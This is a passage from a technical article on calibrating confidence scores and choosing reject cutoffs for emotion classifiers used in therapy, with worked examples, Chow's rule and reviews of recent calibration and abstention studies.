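Setting *a* to 0.7 and *b* to -0.27 changes the five mean scores in the table to 0.86, 0.72, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.43. Each is within four percentage points of the observed share.

*Isotonic regression* builds a lookup table from old scores to the observed share of correct readings, without assuming a particular curve. It requires only that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. For the imagined classifier, it would turn 0.95 into 0.85, 0.85 into 0.75, 0.75 into 0.66 and so on. If the group at 0.65 had been right 70 percent of the time, more often than the group at 0.75, the method would merge the two and give both 0.68. This flexibility makes it more likely to fit chance patterns when there are few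 cases.

After the isotonic repair, the group with an old score of 0.75 falls below the cutoff of 0.70. Now 500 readings pass and 95 of them are wrong, so selective error drops from 22 to 19 percent and coverage from 65 to 50 percent. The developers could have got the same result by keeping the old scores and raising the cutoff to 0.80. The repair makes the displayed scores match how often the readings are right, but it doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing right readings from wrong ones.

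All three methods assume that the relation between score and accuracy stays the same. Suppose a second clinic uses a ceiling microphone, and readings with an original score of 0.85 are right only 55 percent of the time there. The corrected score is still 0.75, because the correction does not account for the microphone. A new language can cause the same problem, as can a clinic whose clients are afraid much more often than those in the calibration data.

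Experiments with medical images suggest how large the problem could be, although they didn't test the three repairs above. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, which trains a model to state its confidence, on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text. ECE was 0.068 on the benchmark that had supplied the training data and 0.229 and 0.360 on two others. Those two were also harder, and the model's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. A clinic that installs a calibrated classifier would need some labelled recordings of its own to check whether the calibration still holds.

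### A calibrated score can still be useless for a cutoff

A system could ignore the differences between segments and give all 1,000 readings a score of 0.67, its average accuracy. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A cutoff of 0.70 would hide everything, and a cutoff of 0.60 would show everything, including all 330 wrong readings. No cutoff could help. (The Brier score does register the loss: it rises from 0.204 to 0.221.)

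Such a system lacks *metacognitive sensitivity*, Li and Steyvers's term in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) for the tendency of right answers to score higher than wrong ones. They measure it with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The imagined classifier's AUC of 0.70 is unrelated to its cutoff of 0.70. Medical papers often report a different AUC, which measures how well a tool separates people with a condition from people without it. A high value for that AUC does not imply a high value for this one.

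In their model, the log-odds of the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for right readings and one for wrong ones. The AUC then depends only on *d*, the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Curves that coincide give 0.50, curves one standard deviation apart give 0.76, and curves two apart give 0.92. From this, Li and Steyvers derive that a less accurate system can support better decisions than a more accurate one if its scores rank its answers better, because the user can then tell when to rely on their own judgment. The derivation assumes that the user knows exactly how reliable their own judgment is and always switches at the best point, which is a demanding assumption for a therapist. Under the same derivation, the better-ranking system has no advantage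 when the user is only guessing.

The system with the lowest ECE can be the wrong one to choose. Senoglu and colleagues compared several methods on MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model. SteerConf, which combines answers to several differently worded prompts, had an ECE of only 0.050 but an AUC of 0.693. The model trained with their own method had a much worse ECE, 0.184, but its AUC was 0.926 and it was more accurate on this benchmark. ECE measures neither of these advantages. SteerConf's ECE was low because its scores clustered near the average accuracy, much like those of the system that always outputs 0.67.

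Its higher ECE is also easier to fix than poor ranking. According to Li and Steyvers, Platt scaling can often correct calibration afterwards, whereas improving ranking typically requires changing the model or its training. A developer choosing between models should therefore first compare how well their scores rank the readings, and recalibrate later.

### Measurements on emotion models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measured the calibration of models that classify emotion. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmoScene, a set of 4,731 short scenes written by GPT-4o. Three annotators decided which of eight emotions the main character felt in each scene. Seven open models, none of them recent, then answered yes or no for each emotion: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Nemo,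 Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Token-based confidence was far too high. Its average ranged from 0.92 to 0.998 depending on the model, while accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 and ECE from about 0.15 to 0.23. Even with an average of 0.92, at most 27 percent of answers could have scored below 0.70, so a cutoff there would have stopped few answers, and almost none from the most confident model. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the annotators chose an average of only 1.77 emotions per scene. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 78 percent of the time.

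Two of the models were instead underconfident when they stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was equivalent to 0.47, but it was right 84 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's average was equivalent to 0.43, and it was right 76 percent of the time. Mistral-Nemo's ratings were close to calibrated. The prompt may explain part of the underconfidence. Its instructions were to answer 1 when a scene gave almost no clues about the emotion, but a scene without any clue to disgust is a good reason for a confident "no". Developers who ask for a confidence rating should make sure that it refers to the chance of being right.

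Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, trained a model to state better-calibrated confidence. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images, and had it name the emotion that a picture evokes and give its confidence *c*. In the last stage of training, part of the reward was ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 - *c*) for a wrong one. On average, this part is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For example, if an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 0.60 gives an average of -0.67, while stating 0.95 gives -1.23.

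The table compares the result, also called EmoCaliber, with two models that had no such training. All the scores are verbalized.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific emotions, familiar image sets | EmoCaliber | 55.0% | 0.136 | 0.709 |
| | GPT-5 | 43.2% | 0.282 | 0.694 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 45.0% | 0.490 | 0.656 |
| Positive or negative, familiar image sets | EmoCaliber | 82.0% | 0.048 | 0.661 |
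| | GPT-5 | 81.2% | 0.034 | 0.743 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 81.5% | 0.121 | 0.675 |
| Specific emotions, unfamiliar image sets | EmoCaliber | 50.4% | 0.122 | 0.722 |
| | GPT-5 | 50.6% | 0.194 | 0.709 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 49.8% | 0.301 | 0.695 |

"Familiar" means that EmoCaliber had trained on other pictures from the same collections, which gives it an advantage over GPT-5 on those collections. Its calibration also held up on three collections not used in its training, so a change of data does not always ruin calibration. But its advantage in ranking was small, and GPT-5 did better on both measures when the only choices were positive and negative. The pictures were photographs and art, and the reference labels describe viewers' feelings, so none of these figures can be carried over to clients' faces.

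The same tests include another case in which ECE alone would mislead. On the positive-or-negative task, InternVL3.5, an open model, had an ECE of 0.025 when Wu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in its answer. That is better than GPT-5's 0.034, but InternVL3.5's AUC was only 0.605, compared with 0.743 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's scores would be the better basis for a cutoff.

*UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest calibration error (ECE) averaged across tasks. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to assign probabilities directly to a list of options instead of writing out an answer. Its average ECE was 0.047 across 41 sets of faces, voices, pictures, conversations and social media posts. Among the models they compared, OneEmo was next with 0.132, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 0.199, MiniCPM-o 4.5 had 0.290 and Qwen3-Omni had 0.296.

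Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.050 to 0.047, at the best temperature of 1.079. Training had a larger effect. One extra pass through the training data raised ECE to 0.105, and two raised it to 0.142. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

UEmo-D1's test cases mostly resemble its training cases, and its three collections of emotional speech all feature actors. When the researchers left one of the six types of task out of training, accuracy on that type fell by 10 to 37 points. Confidence would have had to fall by the same amount to remain calibrated, but they do not report how the scores changed. The low ECE is a good reason to try this design on therapy recordings, but it is not evidence that the design would be calibrated there.

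Tang and Chen found a similar benefit in medical images. They trained two versions of one model on the same images, one that wrote its answers as text and one that scored the options directly. The direct-scoring version had up to ten times less calibration error and about the same accuracy, though the text version was better at counting cells. The direct-scoring version also received more training signals per image, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

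### Whether verbalized confidence carries any information

Before calculating ECE for a language model's verbalized confidence, a developer can check whether that confidence varies with correctness at all. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes choosing a cutoff and computing two rates, the share of wrong answers that pass it and the share of right answers that fall short. The cutoff stops almost nothing if nearly all wrong answers pass, and it stops too much if most right answers fall short. The imagined classifier has neither problem at a cutoff of 0.70, where 44 percent of its wrong readings pass and 25 percent of its right ones fall short.

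Cacioli first applied the screen to 20 models that answered 452 two-option questions and then kept or withdrew each answer. Fifteen models passed: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; Gemma 3 in three sizes; three Qwen3 models; DeepSeek V3.2; and GLM-5. DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95 percent of its right answers. The other four results were indeterminate. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27, but these are too few errors to establish that a model keeps nearly everything. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, whether the model withdrew an answer had no detectable relation to whether the answer was correct.

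These verdicts depend on having enough questions. With half as many, only six of the 20 models reliably got the same verdict. According to Cacioli, a test needs at least 35 errors, and sometimes 139, to show that a model is confident about nearly everything. A very accurate model makes few errors, so it needs a long test.

Changing the question format can also reverse which models pass. In a second dataset, 33 models answered exam questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence scores of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking now separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs between 0.745 and 0.769. The three Gemma 3 models that had passed the first test had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

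The cutoff mattered more than the format. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or higher on 91 percent of the questions. With a cutoff of 50, the screen rejected 24 of the 33 models because almost no answers fell below it. With cutoffs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 models passed. A cutoff of 0.70 copied from another system could therefore exclude almost none of a language model's answers, even if the model's confidence scores contain useful information higher up the scale. Cacioli recommends running the screen at the cutoff the finished system will use. The screen is easy to pass, since Gemma 3 12B passed at a cutoff of 95 with an AUC of 0.505, barely above chance.

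Software errors can produce equally misleading results. The first version of the paper reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong. The corrected version, from November 2026, withdraws this claim because the model had declined to answer 71 questions and the software had recorded them as confident mistakes. In the exam data, 980 of the 1,500 confidence values for GPT-oss-120B were defaults of 50, which the software inserted when it found no number. A developer should remove such values before drawing a reliability diagram.

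### Questions that a model should decline to answer

A language model can also abstain without a cutoff, by replying that it does not have enough information. If models did this reliably, a cutoff would matter less. The best tests of this use medical exam questions, not psychotherapy material.

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini remove key details from medical questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was the right response in 77.55 percent of them. The model abstained in only 13.16 percent of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43 percent of the time. These percentages match 38 of 49, 5 of 38 and 5 of 7, so the sample may have been as small as 49 questions. That would be enough to show that the model rarely abstained when it should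 have, but too few to estimate the rate precisely.

In the study's larger set of models, which included GPT-4.1 and several Qwen models, adding an option to abstain generally raised uncertainty much more than removing the details did. Letting Qwen models reason at length before answering made them slightly less likely to abstain. A developer who wants a model to abstain should at least offer that option explicitly.

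Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They removed the right answer from each list of options and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. The models chose it in a minority of cases:

| Model | Abstained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% |
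| GPT-5 | 19.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated of the five on the ordinary questions, with an ECE of 0.040. When the right answers were removed, its ECE rose to 0.600. Its average confidence fell only from 0.81 to 0.69, while the share of acceptable answers fell from 83 to 19 percent. Its good calibration evidently did not extend to questions with no right answer. The same problem arises when a client is ashamed and a session classifier's list does not include "ashamed."

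However, the test is somewhat unfair to the models. The case descriptions were complete, and only the right option was missing, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true. The models might have chosen an option such as "none of these" more often. Their confidence also hardly changed when the researchers added warnings that details might be missing. But no details were missing in that part of the study, so steady confidence may have been reasonable.

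For GPT-5, a confidence cutoff would have worked much better than relying on the model to abstain. In this test, 80.8 percent of its responses were wrong, but only 18.6 percent were wrong with a confidence above 0.80. Hiding everything at or below 0.80 would have stopped about 77 percent of GPT-5's wrong answers, but only about 31 percent of GPT-4o's. It would also have hidden many of GPT-5's right answers, because its confidence averaged just 0.81 on the ordinary questions.

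## Choosing the cutoff

Any cutoff that hides wrong readings also hides some right ones, so whoever picks the cutoff decides how many right readings to give up. Developers may copy a cutoff that others use or test several on validation data. They may also assign penalties to errors and to withheld readings, commit to a maximum error rate, or start from the number of segments that a therapist has time to check. These methods can produce quite different cutoffs for the same classifier.

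### Where 0.70 comes from

The 0.70 cutoff seems to be popular by convention. No published argument or experiment appears to justify it as a general minimum for readings about people. A conventional cutoff is easy to explain, and a developer who adopts it before testing can't adjust it afterwards to make the results look better. But readings that score 0.70 may be right 60 percent of the time in one system and 90 percent in another, so the same cutoff may protect against wrong readings much better in some systems than in others.

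The prototype in *Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification* (Saha, Patra and Muthu, 2026) processes reports about children who may be at risk. It passes a case to a human reviewer whenever a component's confidence falls below a set cutoff. The cutoffs range from 0.60 to 0.95. Saha and colleagues call these values illustrative and write that they did not come from testing or expert consensus.

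A developer could easily copy a problem in their table. The component that rates a child's risk needs a confidence of only 0.65 in low-risk cases but 0.90 in critical ones. If the component's own rating determines which cutoff applies, a wrong "low risk" passes more easily than a wrong "critical", although the wrong "low risk" could leave a child in danger.

One study did arrive at 0.70 from data. Aryadi, Pratomo and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid artificial intelligence framework for patient emotion recognition in dentistry*, recorded 12 dental consultations and labelled 2,160 patient utterances with one of six emotions. A small neural network classified each utterance. When its highest softmax score was below the cutoff, a language model classified the utterance again, and its answer replaced the network's. The researchers searched from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and reported these results:

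| Cutoff | Average F1 | Sent to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 22% |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 82% |

A cutoff of 0.70 scored only 0.01 better than 0.80, a difference that could come from a handful of the roughly 324 utterances in the validation set. Even the improvement over the network alone, from 0.87 to 0.92, was not statistically significant.

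The system also never withheld a reading. It used 0.70 only as the cutoff below which a second model took over. Withholding the network's readings below that cutoff would have hidden many correct ones. The network was wrong about 13 percent of the time overall, so even if all its errors had scored below 0.70, nearly two thirds of the hidden readings would have been right.

Tuning the cutoff on validation data fits it to the classifier in use, but the developers must decide what to optimise. If they look only at accuracy among the readings that pass, they will tend to choose a cutoff that hides almost everything. Aryadi and colleagues avoided this because every utterance still received a label and counted towards F1. A system that withholds readings needs another way to count the ones it withholds.

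Developers should also keep the individual scores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) withheld a classification if its confidence was below 0.6 or its entropy was too high. The rule withheld 18 of 1,000 images, 12 of which the model had got wrong, and lowered the error rate from 3.40 to 2.24 percent. However, the records no longer showed which data had produced the 0.6 cutoff, and the scores for each image were gone, so Alshamlan could not work out whether 0.5 or 0.7 would have done better.

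### The risk-coverage curve

With the scores saved, developers can calculate the effect of every possible cutoff. For the 1,000 segments of the imagined session classifier, the raw scores give these results:

| Cutoff | Coverage | Wrong readings shown | Selective error | Right readings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 330 | 33.0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 212 | 26.5% | 82 |
| 0.70 | 65% | 146 | 22.5% | 166 |
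| 0.80 | 50% | 95 | 19.0% | 265 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 45 | 15.0% | 415 |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective error against coverage, with one point for each cutoff. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 33 percent, because hiding readings at random leaves the error rate unchanged. If every right reading scored higher than every wrong one, selective error would stay at zero until coverage reached 67 percent. The imagined classifier's curve lies between these two.

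Each increase in the cutoff removes more right readings for every wrong one than the increase before it. Raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.70 removes 84 right readings and 66 wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. The ratio is about 2 to 1 from 0.70 to 0.80 and 3 to 1 from 0.80 to 0.90.

The curve can also be used to compare two kinds of confidence score on the same classifier. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compares two scores for a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Among the 60 percent of photographs with the highest softmax scores, about 10 percent of the network's answers were wrong. The second, more elaborate score was based on running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varied. At the same coverage, this score left more than 20 percent of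 the answers wrong.

Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, used the curve to avoid choosing a cutoff. They recorded 865 French adults describing how they felt and how they had been sleeping, and trained models to predict who would score above the threshold on various questionnaires. The models abstained when their highest class probability fell below a cutoff, which the researchers moved across its whole range. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which is the average selective error over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The best result on 131 held-out participants was 0.28, for depression as measured by the Beck Depression Inventory.

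This result is less impressive than it looks, because 32 percent of those participants were above the threshold for depression. A program that told everyone "no" and assigned confidence at random would get about 0.32, assuming that "risk" here means the ordinary error rate. On another depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, only 14.5 percent were above the threshold. The same program would get about 0.15 there, better than any model in the study got on any questionnaire, even though it would miss every depressed person. A curve that counts a missed case and a false alarm equally is a poor guide to screening for an uncommon condition.

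### Chow's rule

The curve shows the available tradeoffs. To choose among them, the developers need to decide how bad a withheld reading is compared with a wrong one. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for making this choice, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let *p* be the chance that a reading is right, *E* the cost of showing a wrong reading, and *W* the cost of withholding a reading. Showing a right reading costs nothing. If the system shows the reading, the expected cost is the chance of an error times its cost, (1 - *p*)*E*. If the system withholds it, the cost is *W* whether or not the reading was right. Showing is at least as good when

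$$(1-p)E \le W$$

Dividing by *E* and rearranging gives the cutoff:

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{W}{E}$$

If withholding a reading does 30 percent as much harm as showing a wrong one, the system should show readings that have at least a 70 percent chance of being right. This is the best available argument for a cutoff of 0.70, but it depends on the 30 percent figure. Suppose a therapist spends one minute rewatching each withheld segment. The ratio is 0.30 if a wrong reading does as much harm on average as wasting three minutes and twenty seconds of her time. If a wrong reading does as much harm as wasting ten minutes, the ratio is 0.10 and the cutoff should be 0.90.

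When withholding a reading is bad enough compared with showing a wrong one, the rule is to show every reading. The highest of five class scores is at least 0.20, so a five-class session classifier should show every reading if withholding one is at least 80 percent as bad as an error. With two classes, the threshold is 50 percent.

The ratio can differ between segments. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection penalty that can vary by input. A gap in the timeline may matter little when the therapist remembers the moment well, but much more when she is reviewing a recording for a colleague.

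At a ratio of 0.30, the costs for the 1,000 segments are as follows, with one wrong reading as the unit:

| Raw cutoff | Cost of wrong readings | Cost of withheld readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| 0.60 | 212 | 60 | 272 |
| 0.70 | 146 | 105 | 251 |
| 0.80 | 95 | 150 | 245 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 210 | 255 |
| Hide everything | 0 | 300 | 300 |

A cutoff of 0.80 gives the lowest total loss, 245, although Chow's rule gave 0.70. The two differ because *p* in the rule is the real chance of being right, which this classifier's raw scores overstate. The 150 readings with raw scores between 0.70 and 0.80 are right only 66 percent of the time, so showing them all adds 51 to the loss, while withholding them adds 45. Recalibrating the scores and keeping the cutoff at 0.70 would withhold the same readings and give the same total loss.

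The difference of 6 between the totals for 0.70 and 0.80 is too small to decide between them. The confidence interval for the accuracy of readings between those cutoffs reaches 73 percent, so their true accuracy could be slightly above the 70 percent needed to make them worth showing. At this ratio, showing everything or hiding everything is clearly worse than using any of the four cutoffs.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the share of cases the system rejects at each threshold. If the probabilities were exact, developers could calculate selective error without reference labels by averaging the passing readings' chances of being wrong. For the imagined classifier at 0.70, this calculation would give 12.7 percent instead of the actual 22.5 percent, because the raw scores are too high. A vendor that quotes an error rate should disclose whether it counted the errors or calculated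 the rate from the scores.

### What a chosen cutoff implies about costs

Many developers will find it hard to state a ratio. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car, where it's difficult to say how bad handing control back to the driver is compared with making a mistake. But anyone who chooses a cutoff has implicitly accepted some range of ratios. Kompa and colleagues note that rules based on how bad each outcome is can be converted into rules based on a target error or coverage, and vice versa.

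In the 1,000 segments, 25 percent of readings with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 are wrong, compared with 34 percent of those between 0.70 and 0.80. A cutoff of 0.80 shows the first group and hides the second, so it is the best of these cutoffs if withholding a reading is between 25 and 34 percent as bad as showing a wrong one.

| Raw cutoff | Best if withholding costs this share of an error |
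|---|---|
| 0.60 | 44% to 59% |
| 0.70 | 34% to 44% |
| 0.80 | 25% to 34% |
| 0.90 | 15% to 25% |

This is probably the easiest way to discuss a cutoff with clinicians. A therapist may have no opinion on whether the cutoff should be 0.70 or 0.80, but she can say whether she would accept two gaps in the timeline to avoid one wrong emotion. If she would, she considers a gap at most half as bad as an error. If she would accept four gaps but not five, she considers a gap between 0.20 and 0.25 times as bad as an error, and the cutoff for these raw scores should be 0.90.

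### Errors of unequal cost

Some wrong readings do more harm than others when a session classifier includes a class for suicidal distress, so we can't keep treating them all as equally harmful. A therapist who sees "angry" for a neutral client may write a slightly wrong note, but one who sees "angry" for a client who was thinking about suicide may miss the most important moment of the session.

The rule extends to this case if the developers list a cost for each kind of mistake. Let $C_{a,k}$ be the cost of showing reading *a* when the right answer is *k*, and $p_k$ the chance that *k* is right. The expected cost of showing *a* is

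$$\text{cost}(a) = \sum_k C_{a,k}\,p_k$$

The system finds the reading with the lowest expected loss and shows it if that loss is no higher than *W*. Otherwise it withholds the reading.

Suppose that showing "angry" has a harm score of 1 if the client was neutral and 20 if she was in suicidal distress. Wrongly showing "suicidal distress" has a harm score of 0.4, because it leads only to a careful question, and withholding the reading has a score of 0.3. For one segment, the calibrated probabilities are 0.90 for "angry", 0.06 for "neutral" and 0.04 for "suicidal distress". The expected harm is 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 20 = 0.86 for showing "angry" and 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.384 for showing "suicidal distress". Both are higher than 0.3, so the system should withhold the reading, even though the 0.90 probability of "angry" is above a cutoff of 0.70.

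When suicidal distress is the only alternative, "angry" needs a probability of at least 0.985. For "suicidal distress" itself, showing the reading is worthwhile when 0.4(1 - *p*) is at most 0.3, which means a probability of 0.25 or more. A single cutoff of 0.70 would hide a 40 percent chance that the client was suicidal, which few therapists would want. (The costs are invented, and a real service would have to agree on its own.)

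The calculation assumes that the therapist looks at what the system withholds. If she takes a gap to mean that nothing happened, withholding also leaves the distress undetected, so its expected loss in this segment rises to 0.3 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.10. Showing "possible suicidal distress" would then have the lowest expected loss, at 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.38, even though the probability of such distress is only 4 percent. The right cutoff therefore depends on how users respond to gaps, which developers have to test.

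### Two cutoffs with an uncertain band between them

For a yes-or-no reading such as "signs of depression", the same reasoning gives two cutoffs on the estimated risk *p*. The system shows "no" when the expected cost of a miss is low enough and "yes" when the expected cost of a false alarm is low enough:

$$\text{"no" if } p \le \frac{W}{C_{\text{miss}}} \qquad\qquad \text{"yes" if } p \ge 1 - \frac{W}{C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

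The product withholds its answer when the estimated probability of depression falls between two cutoffs. If the harm of withholding is rated 0.3, a false alarm 1 and a miss 5, the cutoffs are 0.06 and 0.70. "Signs of depression" then needs a confidence of 0.70, but "no signs of depression" needs 0.94. A product that requires 0.70 for both answers treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) chose their cutoffs in nearly this way in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*. They had several GPT-5 models estimate the chance that an image from inside the bladder showed a tumour. They set the penalty for a miss at 2, a false alarm at 1 and an abstention at 0.15. With calibrated probabilities, the formulas would give cutoffs of 0.075 and 0.85. Instead of using these values, they tried pairs of cutoffs in steps of 0.01 on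 a fifth of the images and kept the pair with the lowest total penalty. For GPT-5 with their most detailed prompt, that pair was 0.05 and 0.85, close to what the formulas give.

Searching directly for the pair of cutoffs with the lowest loss is usually safer than using the formulas. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which no real classifier provides. A search uses the errors the classifier actually makes, so it partly compensates for scores that are too high or too low.

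The two cutoffs raised GPT-5's accuracy from 86.7 to 98.1 percent, at 62 percent coverage. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the final test seems to include the images used to pick the cutoffs, and all the images came from 23 patients.

The researchers also chose the 0.15 penalty for abstaining rather than measuring it. They included it to keep the search from abstaining on everything, which it did anyway for GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model. The choice of penalty affects how systems compare. GPT-5-Mini with the simplest prompt had an accuracy of 94.5 percent but a coverage of 84.3 percent. The reported percentages imply a total penalty of about 105 for GPT-5 and about 119 for GPT-5-Mini. If the penalty for abstaining had been 0.25, the same cutoffs would have given totals of about 159 and 141, making GPT-5-Mini the better system.

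### A voice tool for depression

Kintsugi Voice, a tool that analyzes the sound of speech for signs of depression, has an uncertain band of this kind. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, published in the Annals of Family Medicine. Three of the five authors worked for the company that made the tool. The researchers recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each spoke for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The reference label was a score of 10 or more, which indicates moderate to severe depression.

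The model's output runs from 0 to 1, and the tool turns it into one of three results:

| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5631 | Signs of Depression Detected |
| 0.4449 to 0.5631 | Further Evaluation Recommended |
| Below 0.4449 | Signs of Depression Not Detected |

Of the 4,456 people in the validation set, 920 received "Further Evaluation Recommended". For the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3 percent and specificity 73.5 percent. Judging from these figures and the reported predictive values, about 27 or 28 percent of the definite results were wrong. This selective error is higher than that of the imagined session classifier at 0.70, even though the tool withheld about a fifth of its answers.

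The researchers write that they set the two cutoffs to minimise false positives and false negatives. A wider band would have reduced both, so they must also have limited the uncertain results in some way, but the paper doesn't give a limit. If the scores were calibrated, the cutoffs would imply that withholding a result is about 44 percent as bad as an error, and that a missed case is no worse than a false alarm. A family doctor might well disagree with both assumptions. The paper also doesn't describe a third set of people for a final test, so the cutoffs may have been tuned on the same 4,456 people used for the accuracy figures.

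The uncertain results came from people across nearly the full range of severity, from hardly any symptoms to severe ones, not just from people with borderline symptoms. According to the supplement by Mazur and colleagues, the average PHQ-9 score was 9.7 in both the uncertain band and the whole validation set, with standard deviations of 6.1 and 6.7. A doctor who took "Further Evaluation Recommended" to mean mild depression would be mistaken, because the label means only that the model's reading was uncertain.

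The sample also had far more depression than a typical clinic. Just over 45 percent of participants were above the threshold, while the paper gives a US prevalence of 8.6 percent for major depressive episodes. In the sample, 69.3 percent of "Detected" results were right. If 8.6 percent of a clinic's patients were above the threshold, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 20 percent of "Detected" results would be right. Chow's rule depends on the chance that a result is right in the setting where the tool will be used, so a clinic can't adopt cutoffs from a sample like this one without checking them.

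### Separate cutoffs for each class

Even when all errors are equally serious, one cutoff may not suit every emotion. Suppose "happy" readings scored around 0.75 are right 80 percent of the time, and "afraid" readings with the same score are right 55 percent of the time. If withholding a reading is 30 percent as bad as showing a wrong one, the system should show "happy" and withhold "afraid", which it cannot do with a shared cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections, and separate thresholds for the classes can improve on it.

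Real emotion classifiers do vary this much in performance between classes. In the dental study, the neural network's F1 was 0.96 for sadness and 0.79 for fear. Patients often expressed fear indirectly, with questions such as "Will it hurt a lot?", which the system labelled neutral. A developer might reasonably set a higher cutoff for "afraid" and "neutral" than for "sad".

Setting a separate cutoff for each class requires enough data on each one, which can be hard to find. If 60 of the 1,000 test readings are "afraid", perhaps nine of them score between 0.70 and 0.80. If six of those nine are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 35 to 88 percent, which is too wide to justify a separate cutoff. Developers with small test sets are probably better off recalibrating all classes together and making exceptions only for errors they know to be dangerous.

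### Promising a maximum error rate

A clinic may prefer to set a limit, such as "at most 20 percent of the readings shown may be wrong". The developers then look for the cutoff that gives the highest coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this *bounded-improvement model* to work by Pietraszek in 2005. The model's advantage is that clinicians can understand the limit and check whether it is met without assigning a numerical penalty to any outcome.

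In the table for the 1,000 segments, cutoffs of 0.80 and 0.90 both meet the limit, with selective errors of 19 and 15 percent, and 0.80 has the higher coverage. But a sample with 19 percent errors would not be unusual if the true error rate were 21 percent. To make a promise about future sessions, the developers need an upper bound on the true rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial distribution for this. If *k* of *n* passing readings are wrong, the upper bound *b* is the solution of

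$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate were *b*. With δ = 0.05, the bound is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only 5 percent of the time. Any higher rate would make the sample even more surprising, so the developers can rule it out with 95 percent confidence. The results for the three cutoffs are:

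| Cutoff | Wrong / shown | Observed error | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 20% | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 146 / 650 | 22.5% | 95% | 25.3% |
| 0.80 | 95 / 500 | 19.0% | 31% | 22.1% |
| 0.90 | 45 / 300 | 15.0% | 1.6% | 18.8% |

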